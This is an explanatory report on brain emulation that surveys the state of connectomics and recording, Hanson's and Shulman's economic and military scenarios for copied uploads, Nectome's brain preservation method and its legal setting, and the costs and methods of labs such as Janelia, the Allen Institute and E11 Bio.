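# Private companies and philanthropists as first movers in brain emulation

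## What is brain emulation, and what would it mean to be first?

Brain emulation is the attempt to copy the working structure of a particular brain into software, so that the software behaves as the brain did and for the same internal reasons. Neuroscientists have built partial models of this kind for a worm and a fruit fly. Nobody has come close for a mouse, let alone a person. The subject matters outside neuroscience because software is easy to copy. An emulation of a skilled person would be a skilled worker, and anyone with enough computers could run many copies of it. Governments, companies and charities all pay for parts of the work, and any of them might be the first to finish some part of it.

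*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the processes behind them, while an *emulation* matches the outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom.

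Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions, and may be quite convincing on familiar subjects. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, though, it will most likely invent one, because a diary contains far less information than is needed to reconstruct the writer's brain. An emulation of that brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same test applies to newer projects. *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (The Transmitter, 2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. Unless the parts of that model correspond to actual neurons and synapses, it will be a simulation rather than an emulation at the level of neurons, however well it predicts.

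Nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation needs. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the web edition of the same survey, defines a minimum standard, the *minimal brain emulation*. The model must include nearly all the neurons, an accurate map of the synapses and a diversity of cell types. It must treat each neuron as at least a point that sums its inputs and fires, and it must run on the timescale of individual spikes (the millisecond electrical pulses by which most neurons signal). Plasticity, the change in synapses by which animals learn, is not required, so a model could qualify without ever learning anything. Accuracy is measured separately, by how closely the model's predictions match the living animal. An *upload* is more ambitious than a minimal emulation, because it is meant to carry over one particular animal or person, including memories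 and character.

### The order of work

Emulating a brain requires recording its activity, mapping its structure, and building a model that runs. Working with a single laboratory animal, researchers first record as many neurons as they can while it sees, moves and reacts. They then kill the animal and preserve its brain with chemicals that hold the structure in place. Machines slice the brain into sections, often only tens of nanometers thick, and electron microscopes image each one. Software aligns the images and traces every neuron from one section to the next, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them. Making these maps is called *connectomics*.

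Modelers turn the map into equations and tune them until the model's neurons fire as the recorded ones did. They then check the model's predictions against recordings they held back, and connect it to a simulated or robotic body to compare its behavior with the animal's. They use any mismatches to decide what to measure next.

Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, such as which receptors it carries. That chemistry helps determine how strong the synapse is. *Expansion microscopy* is one way to see it. Researchers swell the tissue in a gel until ordinary light microscopes can resolve synapses, and labels attached to particular molecules survive the swelling.

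The first step, recording brain activity, is the hardest for anyone who hopes to emulate a person. A brain preserved after legal death provides a structure but no recording of its activity. Anyone emulating it would have to infer each synapse's behavior from its appearance, which Zanichelli and colleagues call an unsolved problem. They expect the same problem in any large brain, living or dead, because physical limits make it very hard to record every neuron in a mammal.

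### The state of the field

The table draws on both editions of the survey. Its newer zebrafish figures come from Janelia's *Fish Fire&Wire* and *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Widest recording of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | complete, about ten datasets | roughly half of them |
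| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 to 140,000 | whole-brain draft, proofreading unfinished | about 80% of the brain with a slow method; about a quarter of neurons with a fast one |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete, both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimeter, 0.2% of the brain | about 1 million, in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimeter, about a millionth of the brain | tiny patches, in clinical settings |

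FlyWire, a consortium based at Princeton, published the first wiring diagram of a whole adult fly brain in October 2024, with 139,255 proofread neurons. In September 2026, a team led from Janelia, a research campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, published a map of the complete central nervous system of a male fly (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*). That map holds over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synapses, according to Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*. Google Research's scientists worked on the map and regard a human one as out of reach for now.

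The zebrafish is close behind, and in one respect ahead, because Janelia, Harvard and Google recorded the activity of the same fish they later sliced. But Janelia expects the proofreading to take about 35 person-years, and it was still under way when the partners began sharing drafts. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation, prematurely lists the zebrafish among the animals with complete connectomes.

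The largest dense map of mouse brain tissue covers about 120,000 neurons in a cubic millimeter of visual cortex. It took more than 150 scientists over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*.

Recording is further behind than mapping. No team has recorded a whole brain in any species with every neuron distinct and every spike visible. The usual method, calcium imaging, tracks a slow chemical change that follows firing, and it misses individual spikes in many kinds of neuron. Wang and colleagues built a microscope that scans most of a zebrafish larva's brain 200 times a second, fast enough to detect spikes, using a protein that lights up with voltage. MIT's *High speed microscopy reveals electrical activity across brain* reports that they had hoped the protein would work in every neuron but got acceptable signals from about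 a quarter.

The worm C. elegans suggests that emulating a brain takes much more than a wiring diagram. Biologists published its connectome in 1986, but forty years later no one has a validated emulation of its 300 neurons. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, produces basic crawling, but its signals run from the model's neurons to the body with no feedback from the body. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the slow progress to missing data on how the neurons behave. They cite a 2023 experiment in which Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured the responses of others, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that the anatomy did not predict, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses.

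Jain and Lichtman (2026), two leaders of the fly and fish mapping, call the connectome "the foundational blueprint of brain function". Fly models built largely from the wiring lend this view some support, since they correctly predicted circuits for feeding and grooming. The worm may also be unrepresentative, because few of its neurons spike. Still, a complete map is clearly not enough to emulate a brain, so a new connectome does not mean that an emulation is close.

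All this is the work of very few people. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated in 2025 that fewer than 500 worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even with the neighboring fields included. They suggest that start-ups and focused research organizations, which are nonprofits built around one large engineering goal, may suit the next phase better than university labs. That advice needs a small discount, because one of the five authors, Philip Shiu, holds equity in Eon Systems, a start-up that works on emulation. (Eon ran a fly-brain model in a simulated body in March 2026; by the account in Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), it walked and groomed but could form no memories.)

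### Four ways to be first

"First to emulate a brain" could mean at least four things that differ greatly in difficulty and consequence. In this report, a *first mover* is whoever first reaches one specified stage.

1. A validated small animal. Someone emulates a worm, a larval zebrafish or a fly, and the model passes tests on held-back recordings, on behavior, and on its response when experimenters silence or excite particular neurons. Existing models each pass some of these tests. None does well across the board.
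2. A mouse. This takes about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and a way to infer most of their behavior from structure. The US National Institutes of Health already funds a program, BRAIN CONNECTS, that aims at a complete mouse wiring diagram, as NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* explains. A diagram is the target, not an emulation.
3. One human emulation. It might run slowly, at enormous expense, on a machine built for the purpose.
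4. Human emulations cheap enough to copy in numbers. Here the running cost of one copy falls below what its work is worth.

The gap between the last two stages is easy to underestimate. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second. The largest AI chip they mention, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, holds 288 gigabytes. Meeting the memory requirement alone would take roughly 3,500 to 10,000 of these chips for one emulated person, and millions for a workforce of a thousand. Reaching stage three on that hardware would be a historic scientific achievement, but it would yield only one worker, at very high cost.

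### Why copying is the source of power

In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what changes at stage four. He later expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumes that engineers learn to model small units of the brain before they learn to write human-level AI. They could then move a mind onto a computer without understanding it, much as a programmer can move software to a new machine without knowing why it works.

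Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. A copy of her can start work at once, without a childhood or law school. She will agree to be copied if the copy can earn enough to make its life worth living, and investors will lend the price of the hardware against those earnings. Copying therefore continues until lawyers' wages fall to the least that any such upload will accept, by which time a large share of all contract lawyers may be copies of her. The same happens in other trades, and wages fall while total wealth rises. If scanning a new person costs much more than copying an existing upload, Hanson argues, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every kind of job, which would make those first uploads very valuable to whoever holds them.

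Hanson doubted that brain emulation would give a clear military advantage. He wrote that copied soldiers would be cheap labor, which does not determine whether attack is easier than defense. He made an exception for the speed of the change and the general risks that come with it.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, develops that exception. Citing Hanson's own growth models, Shulman supposes that an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks or less. A country with such an economy could quickly become economically and militarily dominant over countries that lacked emulations or banned them, and might then be able to disarm them. The leader would also benefit from copying emulations. An employer could save a worker's state when it was most alert and start a fresh copy from it for every short task. A government could test one emulation's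 loyalty exhaustively and then staff an army, a police force and a bureaucracy with copies of it, resetting each one before its views drifted. Shulman calls a group of copies willing to be deleted for a common purpose a superorganism. Such a group might accept a war that destroyed 90 percent of its members, because it could replace them afterwards.

Both arguments rest on assumptions rather than data, and their conclusions depend on the growth rate. If a country has a six-month lead and its economy doubles every four weeks, that economy grows about ninetyfold before the others start. If it doubles once a year, it grows by about 40 percent, which is a significant advantage but not enough to disarm the others. Hanson himself noted that the upload population can grow only as fast as factories make hardware for it, and chip plants and power stations seem unlikely to double every month. Shulman's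 conclusion gives governments a reason to take stage four seriously, but it isn't a forecast.

Hanson's premise that AI is harder than uploading also looks less plausible now. Language models already do much of a contract lawyer's text work, and they are as easy to copy as emulations would be. If AI systems can fill most jobs by the time human emulation works, cheap emulations will add much less to a country's power than either author supposed.

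The chip arithmetic, however, is based on 2025 hardware. If computing gets much cheaper while scanning and modeling stay hard, thousands of copies will already be affordable when the first human emulation arrives, and stages three and four will come almost together. Hanson concluded more generally that the longer uploading is delayed, the more sudden the change will be and the greater the advantage of the earliest uploads.

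### What private actors want

Private groups need different stages, and those that want knowledge need only the first two. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit mapping laboratory, does not need a human emulation to reach its goal of routine, affordable mouse connectomes, which would let scientists compare many brains in development, health and disease.

People who pay to have their brains preserved want to live on after death. They need stage three in its strictest form, since a model that did their job but lacked their memories would be worthless to them. They have no particular use for stage four, except that it would make their own emulation affordable. Hanson guessed that many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after legal death, if it was easier to get permission to dissect and experiment on their brains than on other people's.

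Companies can profit early by selling tools or testing neurological treatments on a model brain. The large profits come at stage four, when investors have little interest in whose mind is emulated. Hanson expected lenders to look for capable people with unusually pliable values who would keep working for very low pay.

A smaller group wants emulation to make AI safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI built on the brain's architecture would be easier to align with human values. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argued that emulation may help people build safe AI, though it is not a stable end state. Unlike the others, this group has a deadline, because a human emulation that arrives after human-level AI is too late to help.

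## Could brain preservation companies get there first?

Brain preservation companies cannot reach any of the four stages alone because they do not build emulators, even though their customers need a human emulation more than anyone else does. Nectome, a start-up in the Portland area with the strongest laboratory evidence in the field, leaves any revival to others in the future. These companies could still supply the brain that someone else emulates. How much power that gives them depends on how hard it is to get a well-preserved human brain.

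### How the method works

In 2015, while working at the California cryobiology company 21st Century Medicine, Aurelia Song, later a founder of Nectome, combined two preservation techniques into *aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation*. She describes the limits of the earlier techniques in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation* (2026). Neuroscientists could fix a brain almost instantly with aldehydes, chemicals such as formaldehyde, but had no plan for keeping it intact for a century. Cryonicists could keep tissue cold indefinitely, but the antifreeze they pumped in pulled water out of the cells and crushed them. Nectome now offers a version of the combined technique.

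1. The client takes a blood thinner before death. Once a nurse or doctor has pronounced death, a surgeon connects tubes at the heart and a pump flushes the blood out of the vessels.
2. The pump sends a fixative, mainly glutaraldehyde, through the same vessels. It links neighboring proteins together and so locks membranes and synapses in place.
3. Over several hours the team adds cryoprotectant, an antifreeze that replaces water in the tissue. Fixed cells can withstand this, if the concentration rises slowly.
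4. The team cools the body to about -32°C. With the antifreeze in place no ice forms at that temperature, so an industrial freezer is enough.

Cryonics organizations usually store bodies in liquid nitrogen at -196°C, where tissue turns to glass and tends to crack. According to Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026), Nectome's scientists calculate that key molecules would degrade by as little as 0.1 percent in 6,000 years at around -35°C. They based this estimate on chemical theory, since no experiment could run that long.

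Delay after death ruins the process because the fixative can reach neurons only through the brain's capillaries. Within minutes of losing oxygen, cells around the capillaries squeeze them shut, the surrounding tissue swells, and clots and trapped blood cells block the capillaries that are still open. Doctors call this *no-reflow*. A blocked region receives neither fixative nor antifreeze, so it keeps decaying and may then freeze. The damage comes in patches, and each patch cuts every nerve fiber that runs through it.

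### A prize, then nine years of work

The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth started the Brain Preservation Foundation, a nonprofit, in 2010 because he doubted that cryonics companies were preserving synapses at all. He raised $100,000 from an anonymous donor (since identified as Saar Wilf) and offered it to anyone who could preserve a whole mammal brain so that its wiring could be traced and was likely to last a century. Song, who had a computing background, was then volunteering at the foundation. The prize led her to join 21st Century Medicine, where she developed the method in about nine months.

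Song's team won the small-mammal prize, worth $26,735 according to Gizmodo, in February 2016 with a rabbit brain. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *A technology designed to preserve synapses across the whole brain*, it narrowly beat a group at the publicly funded Max Planck Institute of Neurobiology. The team won the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig brain. The outside check was more careful than most in this field. Hayworth watched Song work for three days, sealed the samples with tamper-proof stickers whenever he left them, and imaged randomly chosen pieces himself. He and the connectomics researcher Sebastian Seung then traced neurons through the images, which the foundation published.

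But both prizes were for a procedure that no one may legally perform on a person. Song had connected the pumps while the animals were unconscious but their hearts were still beating, so their brains never lost oxygen. In people, surgery can't begin until legal death, and adapting the method to that constraint took her nine more years.

Nectome also lost support after its public debut in 2018. MIT's Media Lab ended a subcontract with the company after press coverage of a "100 percent fatal" service. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome* (2018) reports that MIT cited the scientific premises behind Nectome's commercial plans and some of the company's public statements. MIT added that neuroscientists did not yet know whether any method preserves all the molecules involved in memory.

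### The 2026 pig study

Nectome published its test of the adapted method in March 2026, and Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain* reprints the abstract. The team used pigs because their hearts and brains resemble ours. They stopped each animal's heart, waited some minutes before starting the washout, and examined the results with light microscopes and three-dimensional electron microscopy. When washout began just under 14 minutes after cardiac arrest, membranes, mitochondria and synapses were intact and the team could follow nerve fibers through the image. When it began at about 18 minutes, the tissue had clearly broken down.

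The paper's abstract describes the result as "connectomically traceable whole brains" and puts the window at about 14 minutes. Both claims go somewhat beyond the data. The electron microscope samples came from the brain's outermost layer, according to a New Scientist article that Clark reposted as *Huge leap for brain preservation* (2026). Song also shows a light-microscope image of well-preserved cerebellum, which makes a large hidden failure less likely. But nobody has traced a whole pig brain, and a patch of unfixed tissue deeper down could have been missed. The images also don't settle the harder problem of how strong each synapse was. Song writes that the proteins are still in place but that single proteins are too small to tell apart in the images.

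The 14-minute window rests on three animals. Kalfus, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?*, list one success at 13.8 minutes and failures at 18.3 and 22.8. They also compared 60 studies in six species and found that perfusion worsens quickly with delay, but without a consistent sharp cutoff. Some teams that cooled the body or used drugs to raise blood pressure got fluid through at least part of the brain after 30 or even 60 minutes. Two of the four authors work with Nectome, so the review does not come from a competitor. Fourteen minutes is best read as the longest delay at which the method has worked, in one pig. Partial flow is not much use for making a connectome, so for now the practical advice is still to start within minutes.

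Results in people are worse. Song calls one donor's brain the best-preserved whole human brain she knows of. The donor was a 46-year-old man with ALS, and she began perfusion about 90 minutes after he died. Some regions received no fluid, and Hayworth judged that even a well-perfused region was not traceable.

Nectome would begin preserving a client within minutes of death, but the client would differ from the pigs, which were young and healthy and had not swallowed a lethal dose of sedatives. After such a dose, death can take an hour or more while breathing and circulation fail. In *Nectome* (2026), Max Harms estimates a 45 percent chance that full perfusion will prove impossible in at least a quarter of cases. His pessimism carries some weight because Harms, an AI safety researcher, is a cryonics enthusiast who visited the company in March 2026 and bought two of its discount cards.

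### Four providers compared

Most people who have paid for preservation chose the older method, cooling in liquid nitrogen. Alcor in Arizona and the Cryonics Institute in Michigan do this, usually after a natural death and often after long delays. Sparks Brain Preservation in Salem, Oregon, uses aldehydes, as Nectome does, but accepts people who have been dead for a day or two. Sparks's prices are from its *Services*, and the other prices and all the client counts are from Harms.

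| Provider | Legal form | Price | People preserved | Evidence of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nectome | company, with a separate nonprofit planned for storage | $250,000, whole body | none by spring 2026 | traceable samples from pigs and rats, none from a person |
| Sparks | nonprofit | $45,000 for the brain, $100,000 for the whole body | 21 | good samples from human brains, no proof for a whole one |
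| Alcor | nonprofit | about $200,000 for the body or $80,000 for the head, plus dues | about 250 | no brain shown to meet the prize standard |
| Cryonics Institute | nonprofit | about $28,000, with no emergency team | about 250 | no brain shown to meet the prize standard |

In 2015 Hayworth wrote that Alcor and similar companies had failed to meet his requirements even under ideal laboratory conditions. Part of the problem is measurement. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, which discusses newer rabbit experiments, explains that cooling tissue to a glassy state takes so much antifreeze that the cells shrivel, making it hard to judge whether the connectome survives. It might, but nobody has shown that it does.

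Sparks and Nectome disagree about how long after death a brain can still be preserved well enough. Sparks believes it can achieve "potentially sufficient" preservation up to 24 to 48 hours after death, but concedes that the science is unsettled. Its researchers have more experience with human bodies than Nectome's. *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (Garrood, Keberle and colleagues, 2025) describes work on 77 donors and reports that consistently good perfusion is hard to achieve. When perfusion through the blood vessels fails, Sparks's technicians soak the brain in fixative instead.

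The two companies may be using different standards. Nectome wants every synapse to be traceable with today's microscopes. Sparks will accept a brain from which some future technique might infer the missing connections. Anyone trying to build the first human emulation would want a brain that meets Nectome's standard, because inferring connections would add another unsolved problem.

Sparks keeps most brains in fluid at refrigerator temperature. *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* reviews evidence that tissue stored this way gradually loses its ability to bind antibodies, which scientists use as labels to find particular molecules. An emulator would need those labels to estimate synapse strength. Sub-zero storage may prevent the loss, but according to *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains*, soaking a whole human brain in antifreeze takes about ten months if the antifreeze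 isn't pumped through the vessels.

### Nectome's money

Nectome is small, having raised about $2 million from early investors and federal grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that grew out of the philanthropy of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, later backed a $550,000 investment. Before recommending it, the fund's co-founder Andrew Critch watched Song preserve a rat five minutes after its heart stopped. He then picked slices of its brain at random and had a Berkeley laboratory image them. Half of the brain had spent the night in a 60°C oven to simulate a week or more at room temperature, and it looked as good as the half kept cold.

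Harms estimates that Nectome began 2026 with around $750,000 in the bank and was spending $1 million to $1.2 million a year. A group of Chicago investors had recently backed out of a larger funding round. That would explain why the company started selling before it had a preservation center, a storage site or anyone on staff with a background in finance or marketing. Until the end of April, it offered a preservation for $100,000 and a discount card for $20,000. The card was worth 10 percent off immediately and another 9 percent for each year that passed.

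He estimates that each full-price client costs Nectome about $80,000 for the procedure and a storage endowment, leaving $170,000. If a proper business needs $1.85 million a year for everything else, Nectome must preserve 11 people a year to break even. Song told him that preserving two dogs a month would keep the company viable. At roughly $50,000 a dog, that would bring in $1.2 million a year before costs, about what the company was already spending.

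When he visited, Nectome had not yet preserved a paying human client. It had practiced on more than ten donated cadavers, and its first paid preservation was of a dog.

### Assisted dying and control of the body

Nectome can meet its own standard only where a doctor may legally help a patient die at a planned time. In Oregon, two physicians must each conclude that the patient has less than six months to live. The patient must ask aloud twice, normally at least 15 days apart, and once in writing, and must then mix and swallow the drugs unaided. Oregon, Vermont and Switzerland accept people from other states and countries, but most places with such laws do not. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute are in states with no law allowing assisted dying.

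This is a narrow legal base for a business. Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig To People* (2026) reports that ethicists warn that pairing assisted death with a commercial service could strain the law's purpose and make consent less clear. An independent doctor prescribes the drugs, which gives some protection, but a patient who has already paid $250,000 may feel committed to the date. If Oregon's legislature or its health authority objected, Nectome would lose its only planned site.

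Canada would suit the method better, because doctors there are allowed to inject the drugs, which brings death faster. Nectome hopes to expand there, but the province of British Columbia has barred anyone from selling cryonic storage on the expectation of future resuscitation, under its 2004 funeral act. The ban targets sales made on that expectation, so it might not cover free body donation for research, but a company that charges for a chance of revival would have trouble using that argument. French law is stricter, and in 2006 the country's highest administrative court ruled against a family that wanted to keep its dead relatives frozen, because the law allowed only burial or cremation.

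In Oregon, clients give their bodies to Nectome as research donations and sign over the rights that take effect at legal death. The company plans to transfer legal control of the body to a separate nonprofit after any funeral. The nonprofit would pay for storage from an endowment, but it did not exist in spring 2026.

Nectome also interviews clients about their wishes. It asks whether they would accept an upload if biological revival were impossible, whether they want to be among the first or wait until the technology is well established, and which countries their remains should never enter. Clients can ask to be cremated if war or tyranny makes it likely that someone will seize their body. These instructions come closer to informed consent for emulation than anything a hospital brain bank collects. But a legally dead client cannot sue, so enforcement depends on the nonprofit, the family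 and the courts. Consent is weaker at Sparks, which lets next of kin sign up a relative.

### Are good specimens the scarce input?

Hospitals and universities bank many thousands of human brains a year, mostly hours or days after death. If Song's ALS donor is the best example in the world, then no whole human brain is known to be traceable. Scanning destroys the tissue, so the first human subject will almost certainly be someone who has just died. Lawful access to a brain just after death, with consent to upload and a surgical team in the next room, requires an arrangement very like Nectome's in Oregon.

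Hanson thought cryonics patients might be among the first uploads because they have given permission. Alcor and the Cryonics Institute have that permission for about 500 people between them, but they cannot show that the brain's wiring survives their preservation. Nectome can show well-preserved wiring in a pig, but it has no human patients. In spring 2026, no provider had both patients who had given permission and evidence that its method preserves the wiring.

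But this kind of scarcity would not last long once someone had a working scanner. Song's 2015 method is free to read. She practiced on pigs in the back of a converted U-Haul truck, and by Harms's estimate the chemicals cost less than $1,000 per body. A funded program could hire its own surgeons, recruit terminally ill volunteers and work under the same Oregon law, or just pay Nectome. Song took years to learn the craft, and a newcomer would probably waste some brains. Still, a few years and a few million dollars are little compared with what scanning a human brain would require.

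Stored brains also lack the activity recordings that modelers need. A serious project would therefore prefer to record a living volunteer for months and then preserve that person's brain. Nectome's surgical skill and relationships with dying clients could make this possible, so its procedure is more valuable to a first mover than any collection of stored bodies.

Specimens are scarce today mainly because nobody has been able to use them. They would become a bottleneck if assisted-dying laws tightened, or if a scanner arrived so suddenly that its owner had no time to recruit donors. In either case, a company holding even a dozen traceable brains with written consent could set its own price.

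The other source of influence is the clients. There are probably fewer than 50 new preservations a year worldwide. Song expects thousands a year within a few years, but Harms is 94 percent sure that this is too optimistic. So few clients will not sway a legislature, but some may be very rich. One donor's $100,000 prize started the line of work described here, and a dying billionaire could pay for far more.

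Clients may not use that money to be uploaded sooner. A preserved brain can keep for centuries, and a careful client would rather wait until many others have been uploaded. The exceptions are volunteers who agree in advance to go first. Nectome may preserve people at little cost if they donate their bodies for experiments, including early attempts at revival.

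## What have privately funded brain-mapping laboratories built, and whose money was it?

A preserved brain has to be mapped before it can be emulated, and privately run laboratories have led much of the mapping so far. But governments helped fund most of the big wiring maps, and the laboratories have put nearly all the results online for free, so a private group and a government program would start from much the same data. Flourish, a start-up that raised about $500 million in 2026, could change this, although it aims to build efficient AI rather than emulate a brain.

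### Janelia, Google and the fruit fly

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity founded by the aviator Howard Hughes, owns Janelia and pays for its campus. Janelia has been trying to map the fruit fly's brain since 2006, according to Balwit's *Barcoding Brains*. In January 2020 Janelia and Google published a map of part of the brain, and HHMI announced that the data and the tools for using them would be free. At the time, the team expected to finish the whole nervous system by 2022. It released a first version of the complete map in October 2025 and the final paper in September 2026. This three-year delay, at a laboratory with secure funding and long experience, is some reason to doubt schedules for mapping a mouse brain.

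*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of the brain and nerve cord of one male fly, together about the size of a poppy seed. The team cut the tissue into 66 pieces, according to *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* by UKRI, the British government's research funder. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months, repeatedly scanning the surface of each piece and shaving off a layer a few nanometers thick. The resulting image has 160 trillion voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, each 8 nanometers across. Software then traced the neurons, and people spent about 44 person-years correcting its work. The finished map has 166,691 neurons of 11,691 types.

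Software detected 312 million synaptic sites where one neuron receives signals from another. Nearly one in five of its detections was wrong, and it missed a similar share of the real sites. In 40.1 percent of the detected connections, or about 125 million, both sides belong to proofread neurons. This is close to the 124 million connections that UKRI reports. The map therefore contains essentially every neuron but only about two-fifths of the detected connections. The rest end in fragments that nobody has attached to a neuron. Berg and colleagues report that earlier fly maps are no more complete. The map is probably good enough for finding circuits, because strongly linked neurons share many synapses and the map will include some of them, but an emulator would have to guess the missing connections.

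Anyone can download the images, the traced neurons and the wiring table. UKRI names the funders but not the amounts they gave. They are the UK's Medical Research Council, HHMI, the medical charity Wellcome, the German foundation Boehringer Ingelheim Fonds, and a Cambridge scholarship trust.

Google's connectomics group works mainly through partners like these, and contributes software, staff and computing time. Its researchers helped trace the male fly's neurons and built the main 3D viewer for FlyWire's map of a female fly's brain. With a Harvard laboratory, Google released the map of a cubic millimeter of human brain tissue in 2024. Google would be hard to replace, but other groups can do this work too. Princeton's laboratories did the automatic tracing for FlyWire and for the largest mouse map.

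### The mouse cube was a government project

The Allen Institute in Seattle is an independent nonprofit founded by Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft. Its best-known contribution to connectomics is a map of a cubic millimeter of mouse visual cortex, produced through a project called MICrONS (Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks). Although the institute is private, its *Scientists complete largest wiring diagram and functional map of the brain* (2025) credits the project's funding to two government sources, IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and the BRAIN Initiative of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). An IARPA program manager coordinated the work.

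Scientists at Baylor College of Medicine and Stanford recorded the activity of a mouse's neurons while it watched movies and YouTube clips. Allen Institute staff then cut the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices and imaged them, and a Princeton team traced the cells. The resulting dataset covers over 200,000 cells, including non-neuronal cells, and 523 million synapses. It takes up 1.6 petabytes and is free to use. An intelligence agency paid for much of it. The dataset is the closest thing yet to the combined record of activity and structure that emulating a mammal would require.

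The mouse map is much less finished than the fly's. In *Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context*, Park, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) point out that a release of about 1,500 proofread cells took more than a million manual corrections, or roughly 700 per cell. At that rate, a whole mouse brain of 70 million neurons would take almost 50 billion. Lost slices also forced the mapping team to reconstruct the tissue in separate blocks.

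### How E11 Bio tries to remove the proofreader

E11 Bio, in the San Francisco Bay Area, aims to lower the cost of mapping a whole mammalian brain. In *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, its co-founder Payne (2024) adapts a Wellcome estimate of what one mouse connectome would cost with electron microscopes: $300 million for imaging, $800 million for aligning the images and tracing neurons by software, and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading.

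Payne puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total. On these figures it is 86 to 95 percent, which hardly weakens the argument. The fly numbers are harder to reconcile. Balwit reports that the first adult fly brain cost over $40 million, about 95 percent of it for proofreading. But the 44 person-years spent on the male fly would cost less than $9 million even at $200,000 a year. The larger sum may include years of building software and labeling cells. The exact share is uncertain, but any method that needs a person to check each neuron in a mouse will be very expensive.

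Tracing software makes two kinds of mistake. It splits one neuron into pieces or merges two neurons into one, because neighboring fibers look alike in a gray image. A person then has to check which fibers belong together. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, makes neighboring neurons chemically different, which gives the software a second kind of evidence. Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025) explain the steps in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*.

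1. Researchers inject a living mouse's brain with a mixture of modified viruses. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 versions of a fluorescent protein, and the versions differ only in a short tag. Several viruses infect each neuron at random, so it fills up with its own subset of the 18. That subset is its barcode.
2. They slice the brain and swell the slices fivefold in a gel. They stain the tissue with antibodies that stick to particular tags, photograph it with a light microscope, wash the antibodies out, and repeat this for seven rounds. The same rounds pick out five proteins found at synapses.
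3. A neural network averages the barcode signal within each cell to reduce noise. The tracing software then uses the barcodes along with the shapes to draw boundaries. Where two touching fibers have different barcodes, it keeps them apart, which prevents merges.
4. The software compares the fragments that remain. If two fragments near each other have matching barcodes, it joins them, even when a damaged slice has left a gap between them. This repairs splits.

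Eighteen tags allow 262,143 combinations (2¹⁸, minus the empty one), but the combinations are not equally common, because each tag appeared in about 20 percent of cells. If the tags were independent, two neurons would match on any one tag with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68, and on all 18 with probability 0.68¹⁸, or about one in a thousand. That is low enough to tell apart two touching fibers, but accidental matches are a much bigger problem across a gap, where thousands of fragments might be candidates, so the software only matches fragments that are fairly close together. By the same calculation, about six more tags would make accidental matches ten times rarer.

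In the pilot study, 80 percent of the cells had a barcode that no other cell in the sample shared. With barcodes, the software traced a neuron eight times as far before making an error as it did with a single-color fluorescent image of the same tissue. About half of that gain came from better boundaries and the rest from joining fragments. This is a real advance, but the comparison is not with electron microscopy, where the million corrections were needed, and the gain applies only to the neurons that the viruses had labeled. The volume was 10 million cubic microns, about one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain.

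E11 Bio hopes to help deliver a whole mouse connectome for $100 million, and at the end of 2024 Payne predicted that one could be finished within five years. If the eightfold gain carried over to a whole brain and cut proofreading in proportion, the bill would still be between $0.9 billion and $2.6 billion. Payne also expects imaging at a tenth of the cost and computing at a tenth to a hundredth. Those savings would reduce imaging and computing to between $38 million and $110 million, leaving almost nothing in the budget for people, so the plan works only if human proofreading nearly disappears. It also assumes that barcode diversity and the volume imaged will each grow about tenfold a year, and getting from the pilot to a whole brain would take between four and five such steps. The first paper, promised for early 2025, came out that September.

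Outside software may help E11 Bio. Payne and colleagues suggest combining barcodes with newer software that checks whether a neuron's overall shape is plausible, and other groups, including Google's, are independently improving tracing. If tracing software gets good enough, a mouse connectome could become cheap without barcodes.

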